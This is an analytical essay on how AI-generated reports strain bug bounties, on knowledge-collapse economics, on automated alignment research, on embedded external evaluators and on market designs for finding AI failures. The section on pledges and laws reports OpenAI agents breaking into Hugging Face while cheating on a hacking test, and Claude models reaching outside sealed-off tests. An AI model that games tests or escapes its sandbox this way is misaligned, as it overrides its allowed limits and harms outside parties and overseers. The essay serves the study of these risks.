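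The spring figures fit less well with the worry about crowding out. Curl received reports of about four times as many real vulnerabilities as in 2024 and paid for none of them. Better AI tools probably explain much of the increase, because people from more than two dozen other open-source projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend. When searching takes almost no effort, a person may do it for the credit. Security companies also gain publicity from their finds.

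A count of reports can't show who left, though. Stenberg told Computer Weekly that bounties attract full-time hunters, who concentrate on projects that pay, so some of them may have stopped looking at curl. The severity of recent finds can't show this either, because the latest serious vulnerability dated from October 2023, more than two years before the bounty ended. In a May 2026 post on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg wrote that every vulnerability found in the last few years had been of low or medium severity.

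### What it costs to check a report

In 2025, curl had seven experienced maintainers to assess three or four reports a week. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that assessing a report takes from hours to several days, usually for several people. In his slides, he also said that better reports take longer to assess because maintainers can't dismiss them at a glance.

The slides also quote an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers spend half an hour reviewing each one would cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan.

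Reports that take little effort to produce can end a bounty that both sides want, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose checking a report costs the developer $600, a valid finding is worth $7,000 to it, and the bounty is $2,000. Each valid report gains the developer $5,000 before the cost of checking. The developer gains an average of $150 per report if 15% of reports are valid, but loses $350 per report if only 5% are. It breaks even at 12%.

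Suppose a careful hunter spends $800 worth of time on each report, and half of her reports are valid. On average, she makes $200 per report and the developer makes $1,900. Someone else uses an AI model to write reports for $5 each, and 1% of them are valid. He makes an average of $15 per report, while the developer loses $550. If the developer can't tell their reports apart before checking them, it will close the programme to both of them once he submits enough.

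Lowering the bounty wouldn't solve this, because she would quit once it fell below $1,600, while his reports would stay profitable until it fell below $500. Katie Moussouris, who pioneered bug bounties at Microsoft, similarly told Computer Weekly that even modest payments can attract cheap AI labour.

Programmes can instead limit how many reports a person may send, based on that person's record, and HackerOne says that some now do. This protects established hunters but restricts newcomers, even though a small group of newcomers was unusually productive when Google raised its rewards. Programmes can also use machines to help check reports. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) says that the company, which runs a bounty for flaws in WordPress software, now uses several AI agents to help its staff sort submissions.

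### Google's freeze, and others that stopped paying

On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program, which covers code it publishes, such as the Go programming language. Google blamed "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid", in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

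The freeze exempts reports already sent and reports of supply-chain problems, such as leaked passwords that would let an attacker publish tampered code, according to a statement quoted by TechRadar. The article itself, *Google benches open source bug bounty program*, reports a pause on all submissions. Supply-chain problems carried the largest rewards. For Google's most important projects, a 2025 copy of Google's *OSS VRP* page lists up to $31,337 for a supply-chain compromise and $500 to $7,500 for a product vulnerability. Google also pointed bug hunters to its other bounties and to a programme that pays for security improvements.

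In March, Google had already begun to require higher-quality proof for some reports because many described flaws that the AI had imagined or that hardly affected security, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). Google evidently kept receiving large numbers of reports after the change.

Google published no breakdown of its invalid reports, so it is hard to compare them with the junk that curl stopped getting after it stopped paying. Even in curl's good period, about 85% of reports weren't vulnerabilities, though many of those were real bugs with no effect on security. A stricter programme could also have described the vast majority of curl's reports from that period as not valid.

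The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne runs to reward people who find flaws in open-source software, paused new submissions on March 27, 2026, for a different reason. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne's explanation that AI had increased the coverage and speed of discovery and shifted the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. Node.js, a widely used platform for running web applications, lost its bounty funding and stopped paying hunters. If projects can't fix the flaws they already know about, paying people to find more adds little, even when the new flaws are genuine.

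Intel's bug bounty, which had paid up to $100,000 per flaw, was suspended in September, and Intel gave no reason. In *Intel Appears To End Its Bug Bounty Program*, Phoronix guessed that bug reports made with AI contributed. In *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*, Tom's Hardware reported that AMD's programme was suspended too, but noted that the hosting platform can suspend programmes automatically. Neither suspension is therefore good evidence about AI's effect on bounties.

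Google kept paying bounties in its other programs, but raised some Android rewards and cut some for its Chrome browser. It now asks for short reports with a working demonstration instead of long explanations. According to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, Google still expects to pay out more in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025.

### Flaws that machines reported first

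Curl also has the clearest record of machines finding flaws before independent hunters did. AISLE (2026), which makes one of the analysers curl used in 2025, says its system found 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities fixed in curl's October 2026 release. The company has an interest in the figure, but its announcement quotes Stenberg praising the findings as detailed and accurate. He also credits the skilled people behind the system, so the findings depended on human work too.

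In May, Anthropic's Mythos model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, but the maintainers accepted only one. In August, after other AI systems had reported nothing further, AISLE sent curl 29 findings, and the maintainers judged 28 of them valid. The systems that reported nothing further had therefore missed many problems that another evaluator could find.

Anthropic now scans open-source projects at its own expense. Its service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities on November 5. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were bugs without security consequences, three weren't bugs at all, and one was wrong and suggested a fix that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The scanner thus found real bugs in 41 of 45 cases but greatly overstated their seriousness. Bugs without security consequences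 made up 80% of these reports, compared with about 43% of ordinary reports earlier in the year, although curl had also raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability.

Stenberg adds that AI tends to find problems no user has ever run into, whereas users report problems they hit while trying to do something. A bug count gives both kinds the same weight.

He also thinks somebody else with a capable model would probably have reported the same flaws if curl hadn't asked for the scan. His slides mention duplicate reports from people who run the same tools. In a paid programme, such duplicates would reduce hunters' income, but the loss can't be measured at curl because it ended its bounty in January 2026.

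Pressure on maintainers kept growing even as reports improved. AISLE says that curl suspended vulnerability reporting for a time in July. In October, curl received about ten new reports a day during one stretch, according to Stenberg's weekly email of October 24, 2026, and the team decided to handle all but the most serious ones in public, which lets volunteers help check them.

### HackerOne's figures

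HackerOne's account of the same period is much more positive. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, said in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne’s CEO* that payouts to hunters were 26% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. She expects routine medium-severity findings to earn less, because programmes have less reason to pay for them and hunters face more competition to report them first. Findings that need deeper investigation may earn the same or more.

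Sprague also cited the company's survey, in which 68% of hunters said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties, and 72% called business logic flaws their fastest-growing category. If those answers are accurate, hunters are moving to work that machines do badly, as optimists about premise 3 hope.

HackerOne makes money from bounty programmes and also sells AI tools and red teaming, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It surveyed 408 active researchers on its own platform and 111 security leaders at large organisations, according to the page for its *Security Research Report* (HackerOne, 2026). The bigger problem is that a survey of active hunters would miss anyone who gave up bounty hunting because machines were finding the easy bugs. The 68% figure can show that some of those who stayed changed direction, but not how many left.

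The 26% rise in payouts comes from the interview. The report gives $89.1 million for the twelve months to June 2026, which is only 10% more than the $81 million that BetaNews' *The rise of the 'bionic hacker'* cites from the previous year's report. The two percentages can both be right if most of the growth came in 2026, or if the two reports count payouts differently.

Sprague said that submissions had risen to 2.8 times their January 2025 level and valid reports to 1.9 times. Programmes therefore received many more valid findings, although the valid share of submissions fell by about a third. Payouts seem to have grown more slowly than valid reports, which would fit a fall in the average payment per finding, but the figures cover different periods.

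None of this measures search effort. If AI tripled what a hunter finds in an hour, valid reports would grow to 1.9 times their earlier number even if total hours fell by 37%. Payouts could also rise even if the platform had fewer hunters or its hunters worked less. No one randomly assigned programmes to face more or less AI competition, and the tools improved, the rewards changed and companies opened more products to testing, all at the same time.

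Wordfence asks hunters whether they used AI, which gives a slightly closer look at how they work. It pays the same either way, so they have little reason to lie. The share of reports whose hunters said they used AI rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% by April 2026. Volume had grown by 453% since October, so the number of reports made without AI may well have risen, even though their share fell from 84% to about 34%. But Wordfence doesn't say how many of the extra reports were valid, and these figures again measure reports, not the hours hunters spent searching.

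Fully automated bug hunters were still rare on HackerOne in 2025. According to BetaNews, they had submitted just over 560 valid reports, while the platform's next annual report listed 92,194 from all sources. AI probably affected the platform mostly through people who used it.

Finding more flaws also leads to more fixes only up to a point. HackerOne reports that companies resolved critical flaws 61% faster than two years earlier, yet the number of valid reports still open grew by 131%. Some flaws will stay unfixed for months, whoever finds them. Security leaders in the survey said that just confirming a critical finding takes 30 hours on average.

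### Bounties for failures of AI models

AI companies now run their own bounties. Google's *How we’re securing the AI frontier* introduces a separate reward programme for its AI products. SecurityWeek lists a top reward of $20,000 for that programme and also mentions an OpenAI programme for abuse and safety risks. OpenAI evidently accepts AI-assisted work in its bounties, since Tom's Hardware reports that it paid $6,500 to researchers who had used a model from its rival Anthropic to find a chain of exploitable flaws. That was a security finding, though, and not necessarily a failure in how a model behaves.

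HackerOne's figures suggest that this market is growing. Valid reports of AI vulnerabilities rose by 222% in two years, and Sprague said that the number of programmes with AI products in scope doubled, which would mean about 60% more valid reports per programme. But that rate is uncertain, because HackerOne had announced in 2025 that 1,121 programmes included AI, 270% more than a year earlier. Both growth figures for programmes can be right only if the number later fell or the company changed how it counts.

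Reports of leaked system prompts, the hidden instructions developers give a model, grew fastest, by 557%. These leaks are pattern failures, and a program can check for them by comparing two pieces of text. Reports of misinformation rose by 455%. Recognising some misinformation takes knowledge of a subject or a place, which makes it closer to a contextual failure, but HackerOne doesn't say how many reports were of this kind, or how many reports there were to begin with.

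Public contests make comparison easier because everyone attacks the same targets. They can also allow participants to automate their attacks. On Crucible, the practice site in the study by Mulla and colleagues, users automated only about 5% of their attempts at a challenge up to March 2025. By October 2026, according to Stenberg, every one of the hundreds of vulnerability reports curl had received in recent months involved AI. If red-teamers have changed their habits as quickly, the older contests are weak evidence of how people search for AI failures now.

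## Safety researchers and the knowledge that searching leaves behind

Bounty hunters sell findings one at a time, but safety researchers on a salary or a grant often produce something that others can use after the job ends. A researcher who tests a chatbot for a hospital reports whether it is safe to use there. During the testing, she may also describe a category of failure that had no name, work out a method that others can copy, or train a junior colleague. The hospital pays for its answer, and other people get the rest for free. If the hospital can get that answer from an automated evaluator, the researcher may lose the work that also produced these other benefits.

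### How shared knowledge can collapse

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) study this problem for decisions in general, such as how to treat a patient or invest money. Their model is purely theoretical and has four steps.

1. Each person has to estimate two quantities. One is general and the same for everyone, such as how a disease works. The other is specific to her own case, such as her patient's condition. Knowing about the case is worth nothing without the general knowledge.
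2. She chooses how much effort to make. Effort tells her more about her own case and also adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. Her contribution is too small to affect her own results, so she ignores it when she decides.
3. The next generation inherits the shared knowledge, but some of it has gone out of date because the world has changed.
4. A machine arrives that advises each person about her own case. It adds nothing to shared knowledge.

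In the simplest version, her chance of success is

G(*X*) × G(*Y*)

where *X* is the precision of general knowledge (one divided by its variance), *Y* is the precision of what she knows about her own case, and G is the chance that an estimate of that precision is close enough to be useful. Her effort and the machine's advice both raise *Y*. Each increase in *Y* is worth less than the one before, so a better machine lowers the return to her effort. General knowledge raises that return, because it multiplies the value of whatever she learns about the case.

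Between generations, general knowledge changes according to

next *X* = 1 / (1/(*X* + *C*) + *D*)

where *C* is what the current generation contributes and *D* is the uncertainty that a changing world adds.

Whether shared knowledge can disappear depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage change in effort when its return changes by 1%. The critical value is 4. When little shared knowledge is left, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter, but also cuts the return to effort by about 29%. With an elasticity of 4, effort also falls to a quarter, which is just enough to maintain the remaining knowledge. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, so the knowledge keeps shrinking towards zero. With an elasticity of 2, effort falls only to a half, and the knowledge recovers.

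In this example, the numbers are invented and each person's effort adds only slightly to her own precision. Before the machine, people get the general question right 95% of the time and their own case right 68% of the time, so they succeed 65% of the time. The machine doubles the precision of what they know about their own cases, which immediately raises the 68% to 84% and the success rate to 80%. But the return to effort falls by 57%. If the elasticity is 5, effort falls by more than 98%, and almost nobody replaces the general knowledge that goes out of date. With *D* at 0.1, the success rate drops below the original 65% by the sixth generation and eventually approaches zero. If the elasticity is 1, the success rate settles at about 75%, which is still higher than before the machine.

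A more accurate machine therefore helps the people who use it now but harms those who come later. Acemoglu and colleagues prove, under a mild condition, that long-run welfare peaks at some limited level of accuracy and falls beyond it, even when the elasticity is below 4. When the elasticity is above 4, the best level of accuracy can be close to the level that makes collapse certain. If people share knowledge very widely, the best level is more than 80% of the collapse level, according to the formulas.

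### Applying the model to failure search

The model isn't about AI testing, so it applies there only by analogy. General knowledge would be the known categories of failure and the methods of testing for them. A person's own case would be whether one AI system is safe for one use, and the machine's advice would be an automated evaluator's report. The analogy fits in two respects. The report is of little use to somebody who doesn't know which failures to ask about, and new AI systems make old knowledge of failures out of date.

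In the model, "context-specific" knowledge means the answer to one person's question, and standard tests may be enough to provide it. But if the answer depends on contextual failures that the evaluator misses, the evaluator replaces less of that person's effort than it does in the model.

The model also holds the automated evaluator's accuracy constant when shared knowledge disappears. That may be too optimistic, because an evaluator that works from a list of harms would probably get worse if the people writing the list knew less. The model may understate the rewards for contributing to shared knowledge by assuming there are none. This assumption is roughly true of a consultant whose contract forbids her to publish, but an academic builds her career on publishing new categories and methods.

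### How elastic effort is, and for whom

Nobody has measured the elasticity that the result depends on. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) make this one of their main objections in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. A value above 4 would be very high, since it would mean that people cut their effort by more than a third when its return falls by 10%. The elasticities from Google's bounty programme were 0.2 for ordinary bugs and 1.3 for exceptional reports, and the fact-checkers who received machine advice cut their time by only 8%.

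These figures cover short periods and measure slightly different things. Over a decade, students may choose another field and experienced researchers may leave, so the long-run response could be larger. Kallel and El Louadi argue that collapse depends mostly on people abandoning whole kinds of contribution, which a measure of average effort per task would miss. Their proposed elasticity measures how effort responds to the accuracy of AI rather than to the return to effort, so estimating it wouldn't directly show whether the critical value of 4 has been passed.

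A low elasticity rules out the trap in which knowledge shrinks by itself, but in the model a more accurate machine lowers the long-run stock of shared knowledge at any elasticity.

Another objection, from Robbins's *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, is that everyone in the model is identical and learns only for private gain. Real societies include people whose main work is producing general knowledge and passing it on. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, whose efforts go towards the survival of their dependants, and argues that even a few such people would remove the trap.

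An extension of the model by Acemoglu and colleagues supports her on this. It adds a steady flow of general knowledge that doesn't depend on ordinary people's effort, so the stock no longer falls to zero, though it can still become very low. In the illustration with an elasticity of 5, if dedicated researchers contribute 5% of what everyone contributed before the machine, long-run success is about 58%, below the original 65%. If they contribute 10%, it returns to 65%. A small group can therefore do much of the work that a large population used to do, as long as it keeps working regardless of what the machine can do.

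Safety research also needs new experts to replace those who leave. If automated evaluators take over the simple testing that beginners learn from, there may be fewer experts in twenty years, even if no current expert works less. Robbins proposes creating senior positions for people who audit AI output over long periods and turn the failures into standards and training material. These positions would help only if people could still get the experience needed to fill them.

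Motives other than payoff matter too. Kallel and El Louadi mention professional norms, licensing, reputation and curiosity, which could keep people working when a machine already gives good answers. A researcher might also cut her routine testing but publish almost as much. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in another extension, where the critical elasticity rises from 4 to 8 if halving effort reduces contributions to shared knowledge by only about 29%, and falls to 2 if it reduces them by three quarters.

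Machines may also add to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose protein structure predictions are available to all biologists. In AI testing, the automated searches on GPT-6 Astra found jailbreaks that OpenAI hadn't known about. Such discoveries add to shared knowledge only if the company publishes them, and most are new examples of a known category.

The closest evidence that shared knowledge is shrinking comes from programming. In the six months after ChatGPT appeared, activity on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. Kallel and El Louadi note that programmers may now be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company documents. Even if they are, outsiders can learn little from it.

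Acemoglu and colleagues consider suppressing the machine's advice until shared knowledge recovers, then capping its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi doubt that any developer would agree to this. In AI testing, it would also leave detectable failures in products. The model's other remedy, wider sharing of what people learn, avoids this problem. In the model, it always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely, so a developer that publishes its categories of failure helps maintain the knowledge its own evaluators use.

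### Automated researchers and human ideas

The return to human research on fixing measurable failures may already be falling. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known failures, including deception, prompt injection and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Two of the three researchers list Anthropic as an affiliation, and they did the work during its fellowship programme.

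For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to train the faulty model, trained it for about half an hour and received a score on three to five benchmarks. It could then read the other agents' results and try again. The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and mostly still worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

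The human comparison covered seven of the ten failures. Twenty-eight safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years in the field, supplied 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents learned from every attempt. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is partly luck. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and people achieved 20%, but the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

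Agents are still much cheaper than people. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and a person earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting the computers that trained the models, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's idea. A laboratory that wants to fix a failure that has good benchmarks now has little reason to pay a person for a first proposal.

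Thirty runs in which the agents started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which they chose their own direction. But all of these agents had read a survey of published research, so they were still using knowledge that earlier researchers had left behind, and the result doesn't mean that they could do without human ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique. When the researchers removed the literature survey in a sycophancy test, the share of the possible improvement that the agents achieved fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although each version was run only once.

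The agents also needed people to decide what to fix. Chen, Wen and Kirchner list unknown and rare failures as a limit on the method, because without a benchmark the agents have no score to improve. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the new title restricts the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

Once a failure has a good benchmark, agents may be able to produce a fix within days. This makes proposing another fix for a measured failure less valuable to a laboratory, and finding an unmeasured failure and building a good benchmark for it more valuable. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has far more promising research directions than people to pursue them, so researchers who lose one task should have others to choose from. Whether they take up those tasks depends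 on whether someone funds the search for failures as well as the fixes.

### Pledges, laws and fear of another breach

Demand for some human evaluators rose sharply in late 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. Claude models had also reached outside organisations' systems from supposedly sealed-off tests (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). In September, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

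Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. The July breach happened long before release. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. An evaluator inside the company can examine these procedures by talking to staff and reading internal documents. Apollo tests models for covert misbehaviour and now wants to do this work, so it stands to benefit if the argument is accepted.

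The first agreements soon followed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other groups in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise.

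These jobs are few and specialised, and the demand for evaluators does not extend to bounty hunters or volunteers. One security professional quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* says METR's team has six people and doubts that six can audit a leading laboratory. Evaluation groups may also fill embedded roles with existing safety researchers, which would leave fewer people searching elsewhere.

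How evaluators should be funded and kept independent is also unsettled. Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, which was already its business partner. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators objected to such commercial ties in an open letter. Contact with outsiders can also be risky for employees. OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe the reason was how they communicated with evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this.

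A legal duty is harder for a company to abandon than a voluntary pledge when public attention fades. Anthropic supported SB 315 in Illinois and similar bills in California and New York, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and for a government agency that could block dangerous models. A legal duty to commission an audit would guarantee work for auditors, but it wouldn't guarantee much human searching if auditors could satisfy the law by running automated tests. The effect would depend on whether the law required auditors to look for failures beyond a standard list.

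### How others adjust their effort

Outside safety work can also displace a company's own. Suppose a company would spend $100 million on testing because more testing beyond that point wouldn't pay for itself. If a charity funds $10 million of the same tests, the company can cut its own spending to $90 million, and total testing doesn't change. On this argument, a funder should judge safety work by how much it raises the total after everyone has adjusted, and should favour work that companies have no commercial reason to do.

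The second part of the argument is that visible incidents raise public awareness of risk, which leads companies to spend more on safety and makes governments more willing to act. Work that prevents small incidents may therefore also reduce the pressure for stronger precautions. In the long run, such work could achieve little or even do harm if the small incidents would have prompted measures that prevented a much larger one.

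Both parts apply better to fixing failures than to finding them. A company's own report can't fully replace an outsider's, because readers trust the outsider's report for its independence. An outsider may also find a failure that the company wasn't looking for, and publishing the finding can raise awareness before an incident harms anyone. The second part is also speculative, since nobody can know in advance that a small incident will lead to good precautions, and the incident harms people either way.

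The same reasoning suggests a limit to crowding out. If a company replaces its human testers with software and then has an embarrassing failure, it may hire people again for fear of another, much as the July breach seems to have increased demand for evaluators. This correction happens only when failures become visible. If a chatbot gives harmful advice in a language that neither the company's staff nor the international press reads, the harm can continue for years without leading anyone to spend more on testing.

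## How evaluation markets pool what participants find

People who speak that language may already know about the harmful advice, but the developer can't correct it until somebody reports it. An evaluation market gives them a reason to report it by paying many participants for findings or forecasts about a model, and it combines what they supply. The table compares three designs. The "sponsor" is whoever funds the payments.

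| Design | What earns money | What the sponsor gets | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | A valid finding, normally only the first report of it | A list of findings | In use for AI models and other software |
| Prediction market | A forecast that improves on the last one | A probability | In use for elections, economic data and other events |
| Evidence market | A better forecast, new evidence or both | A probability and the evidence for it | A proposal |

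The price in a prediction market is a probability, so a developer can use it to estimate how likely it is that a serious failure remains, which a list of findings doesn't show. Polymarket and Kalshi, the best-known public platforms, host markets on elections, geopolitics, scientific milestones and economic indicators, according to Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*. Ford, Chevron and General Electric have used prediction markets internally, according to Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*. A developer could similarly open one to its staff and outside testers.

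Prediction markets have two limitations as a way of finding failures. First, somebody must be able to settle the question by a known date. Election results are clear, but people have to judge whether a chatbot gives unsafe advice to Tagalog speakers. Second, somebody has to name the failure before anyone can trade on it, which excludes many contextual failures. The sponsor could ask a broader question, such as whether anyone will report a severe failure of a new kind within a year, but the answer wouldn't tell the developer where to look, whereas a bounty can pay for a specific failure that nobody had thought to ask about.

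### The logarithmic market scoring rule

Most academic work on prediction markets uses a payment rule designed by the economist Robin Hanson, the logarithmic market scoring rule. Traders take turns. Each sees the current probability and may replace it with her own. Once the answer is known, she receives

*b* × [ln(her probability) − ln(previous probability)]

where both probabilities are those of the answer that turned out to be right, and *b* is an amount of money that the sponsor chooses.

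Suppose *b* is $100 and the market on "this model has failure F" stands at 50%. A trader who moves it to 80% gains $47.0 if the model has the failure, since 100 × ln(0.8/0.5) = 47.0. If the model doesn't have it, she has lowered the probability of the right answer from 50% to 20%, and she loses $91.6. If she believes the failure is 80% likely, her expected gain is 0.8 × 47.0 − 0.2 × 91.6, or $19.3.

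She can't earn more on average by exaggerating or understating her belief. With the same belief, moving the market to 90% would earn her $14.8 on average, and moving it to 70% would earn her $16.7.

The sponsor's total payment depends only on the first and last probabilities. If a second trader raises 80% to 95% and the failure exists, he gains $17.2. The two traders together receive $64.2, the same as one trader would for moving the market from 50% to 95%. The sponsor loses most, 100 × ln 2 or $69.3, when the last trader is certain and right. With *n* possible answers and equal starting probabilities, the most the sponsor can lose in paying for information is *b* × ln *n*.

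Traders usually buy shares instead of announcing probabilities. The trader in the example would pay $91.6 for 138.6 "yes" shares, each worth $1 if the failure exists, and the price would rise from 50 to 80 cents as she bought. She could gain or lose the same amounts as if she had announced a probability, but she pays in advance, so the sponsor doesn't have to collect money from traders who lose.

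Unlike a bounty, the rule also pays for a careful search that finds nothing. If the market probability of a failure is 5%, a trader who determines for certain whether the failure exists earns $299.6 for finding it and $5.1 for ruling it out.

### When the price combines scattered information

Suppose a chatbot recommends dangerous doses whenever it and a clinic use different units. There are two possible units, and the chatbot and the clinic are each equally likely to use either. One tester knows only the chatbot's unit, and another knows only the clinic's. They could determine whether the failure exists by combining what they know, but each alone thinks it is 50% likely. Neither moves the market price from 50%, so neither learns anything from the other.

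Ostrovsky uses an abstract version of this example to define the questions on which a market can get stuck. A question is *non-separable* if there are some starting probabilities and some price *v* such that

E[ *X* | what trader *i* knows ] = *v*

for every trader in every possible state, even though the true value *X* differs from *v* in at least one of those states. Otherwise the question is *separable*.

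He proves that if the question is separable, then in every equilibrium the price approaches the value implied by everyone's combined information as the number of trades grows without limit. This holds even with a few large traders who would like to profit by hiding what they know. If the price settled at the wrong level, at least one of them could expect to profit by moving it. If the question is non-separable, then for some starting probabilities there is an equilibrium in which the price stays wrong.

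Many natural questions about failures are separable, such as whether a failure that requires several conditions to hold at once will occur. In the earlier example, a chatbot's advice about a medicine changes with the form of the question, and a nurse knows how her patients ask it. If the evaluator's operator trades on the first fact, the price rises, and the nurse can combine that with what she knows to work out whether the failure occurs.

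The units example also requires clinics to be split exactly evenly between the two units. If 60% of clinics used micrograms, the first tester's honest forecast would be either 60% or 40%, depending on the chatbot's unit, and the second tester could infer that unit from the price.

But small changes in what traders privately know can also make a separable question non-separable, as Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*. In their model, traders can buy more information in every period, and markets on nearly all questions come to combine traders' information as the cost of acquiring it falls. In the units example, either tester could end the deadlock by checking the other's fact. Cheap automated tests might therefore improve an evaluation market by making such checks affordable.

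All of this assumes that traders can assign precise probabilities to what they don't know. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show, in theory and in an experiment with people, that when traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike unknown odds, prices can fail to combine their information even on separable questions. The starting price can then affect the final one. Someone looking for an unfamiliar kind of failure rarely knows the odds precisely.

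### When traders reveal what they know, and when they wait

Ostrovsky's theorem is about where the price ends up, but a developer also wants it to get there quickly. Chen and Waggoner show that the speed depends on whether the traders' pieces of information are substitutes or complements.

Suppose Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again, with *b* set to $100. Each has run a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and the market starts at 50%. The first to reveal a result expects to earn $19.3 and the second only $12.6, because the second result adds less information. Alice therefore trades on her result at once instead of waiting for her second turn.

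Now suppose the failure exists only if two conditions both hold. Each is 50% likely, Alice knows whether one holds and Bob knows whether the other does, and the market starts at 25%. The first to reveal what they know expects to earn $21.6, and the second expects $34.7. Bob has only one turn, so he trades honestly. Alice has a turn before his and another after it, so she does better by doing nothing on her first turn and using what she learns from Bob on her second.

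Chen and Waggoner prove that traders rush to reveal their information in every equilibrium if it consists of substitutes, and wait as long as possible if it consists of complements. The substitute or complement relation must hold strictly, including when a trader reveals only part of what she knows, and traders must be able to work out each other's information from the price. If the information isn't substitutes in this strong sense, some order of trading has no equilibrium in which everyone rushes.

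This is a problem for finding AI failures because the market is slowest when people and machines most need each other's information, and the failure may harm users in the meantime. A sponsor could give each trader a single scheduled turn, since in equilibrium a trader's last trade is always honest. But the trader then couldn't trade on anything she discovered later. A bounty encourages people to report quickly, but it would normally pay neither Alice nor Bob for half the answer.

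### How an evidence market would work

A developer who sees a price of 80% knows that traders expect a failure, but needs an example to fix it. Hossain and colleagues therefore propose paying for evidence as well as forecasts. Their main example is a market for predicting which AI model is better at a task, such as answering medical questions in Tagalog. A piece of evidence is a test question with its correct answer. Traders can submit a forecast, evidence or both.

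The payment rule is the logarithmic one, except that *b* falls as the total quality of the evidence rises. A trader receives

*b*(new) × ln(her probability) − *b*(old) × ln(previous probability)

Suppose two models are competing, the market stands at 50%, and a participant's evidence lowers *b* from $100 to $90. If she leaves the probability alone, she gains 10 × ln 2, or $6.9, whichever model wins, so she earns money from her evidence without taking any risk. If she also raises one model's probability to 80%, she gains $49.2 if that model wins and loses $75.5 if it doesn't. If she believes the 80% figure, she expects to gain $24.3 on average, with $19.3 for the forecast and $5.0 for the evidence.

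The expected payment for evidence is the fall in *b* multiplied by the entropy of her forecast, the measure of uncertainty used in the release review. The payment is therefore largest when the outcome is most uncertain. The sponsor still can't lose more than $69.3 in total, because each fall in *b* reduces what later traders can earn.

An outside event can settle the market, if there is one. Otherwise, the evidence settles it. Once traders have submitted a set number of test questions, the sponsor calculates the share that each model answers correctly and draws the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to

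exp(share / τ)

where τ, called the temperature, controls how random the draw is. A high temperature makes the draw closer to a coin toss, so a trader has less influence on the result when she chooses which evidence to submit.

### What the truthfulness result covers

Hossain and colleagues prove that if an outside event settles the market, a trader does strictly best by reporting her true belief and submitting all her evidence. The exception is a trader who is completely certain of the outcome, who does equally well whether or not she submits evidence. If the evidence settles the market, the guarantee is approximate. For any amount ε, however small, the sponsor can set the temperature high enough that a trader can't gain more than ε by holding back part of her evidence.

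The proof assumes that traders may withhold evidence but can't fabricate it. It also compares payments for a single submission, so it doesn't rule out waiting for a better moment, as Alice did.

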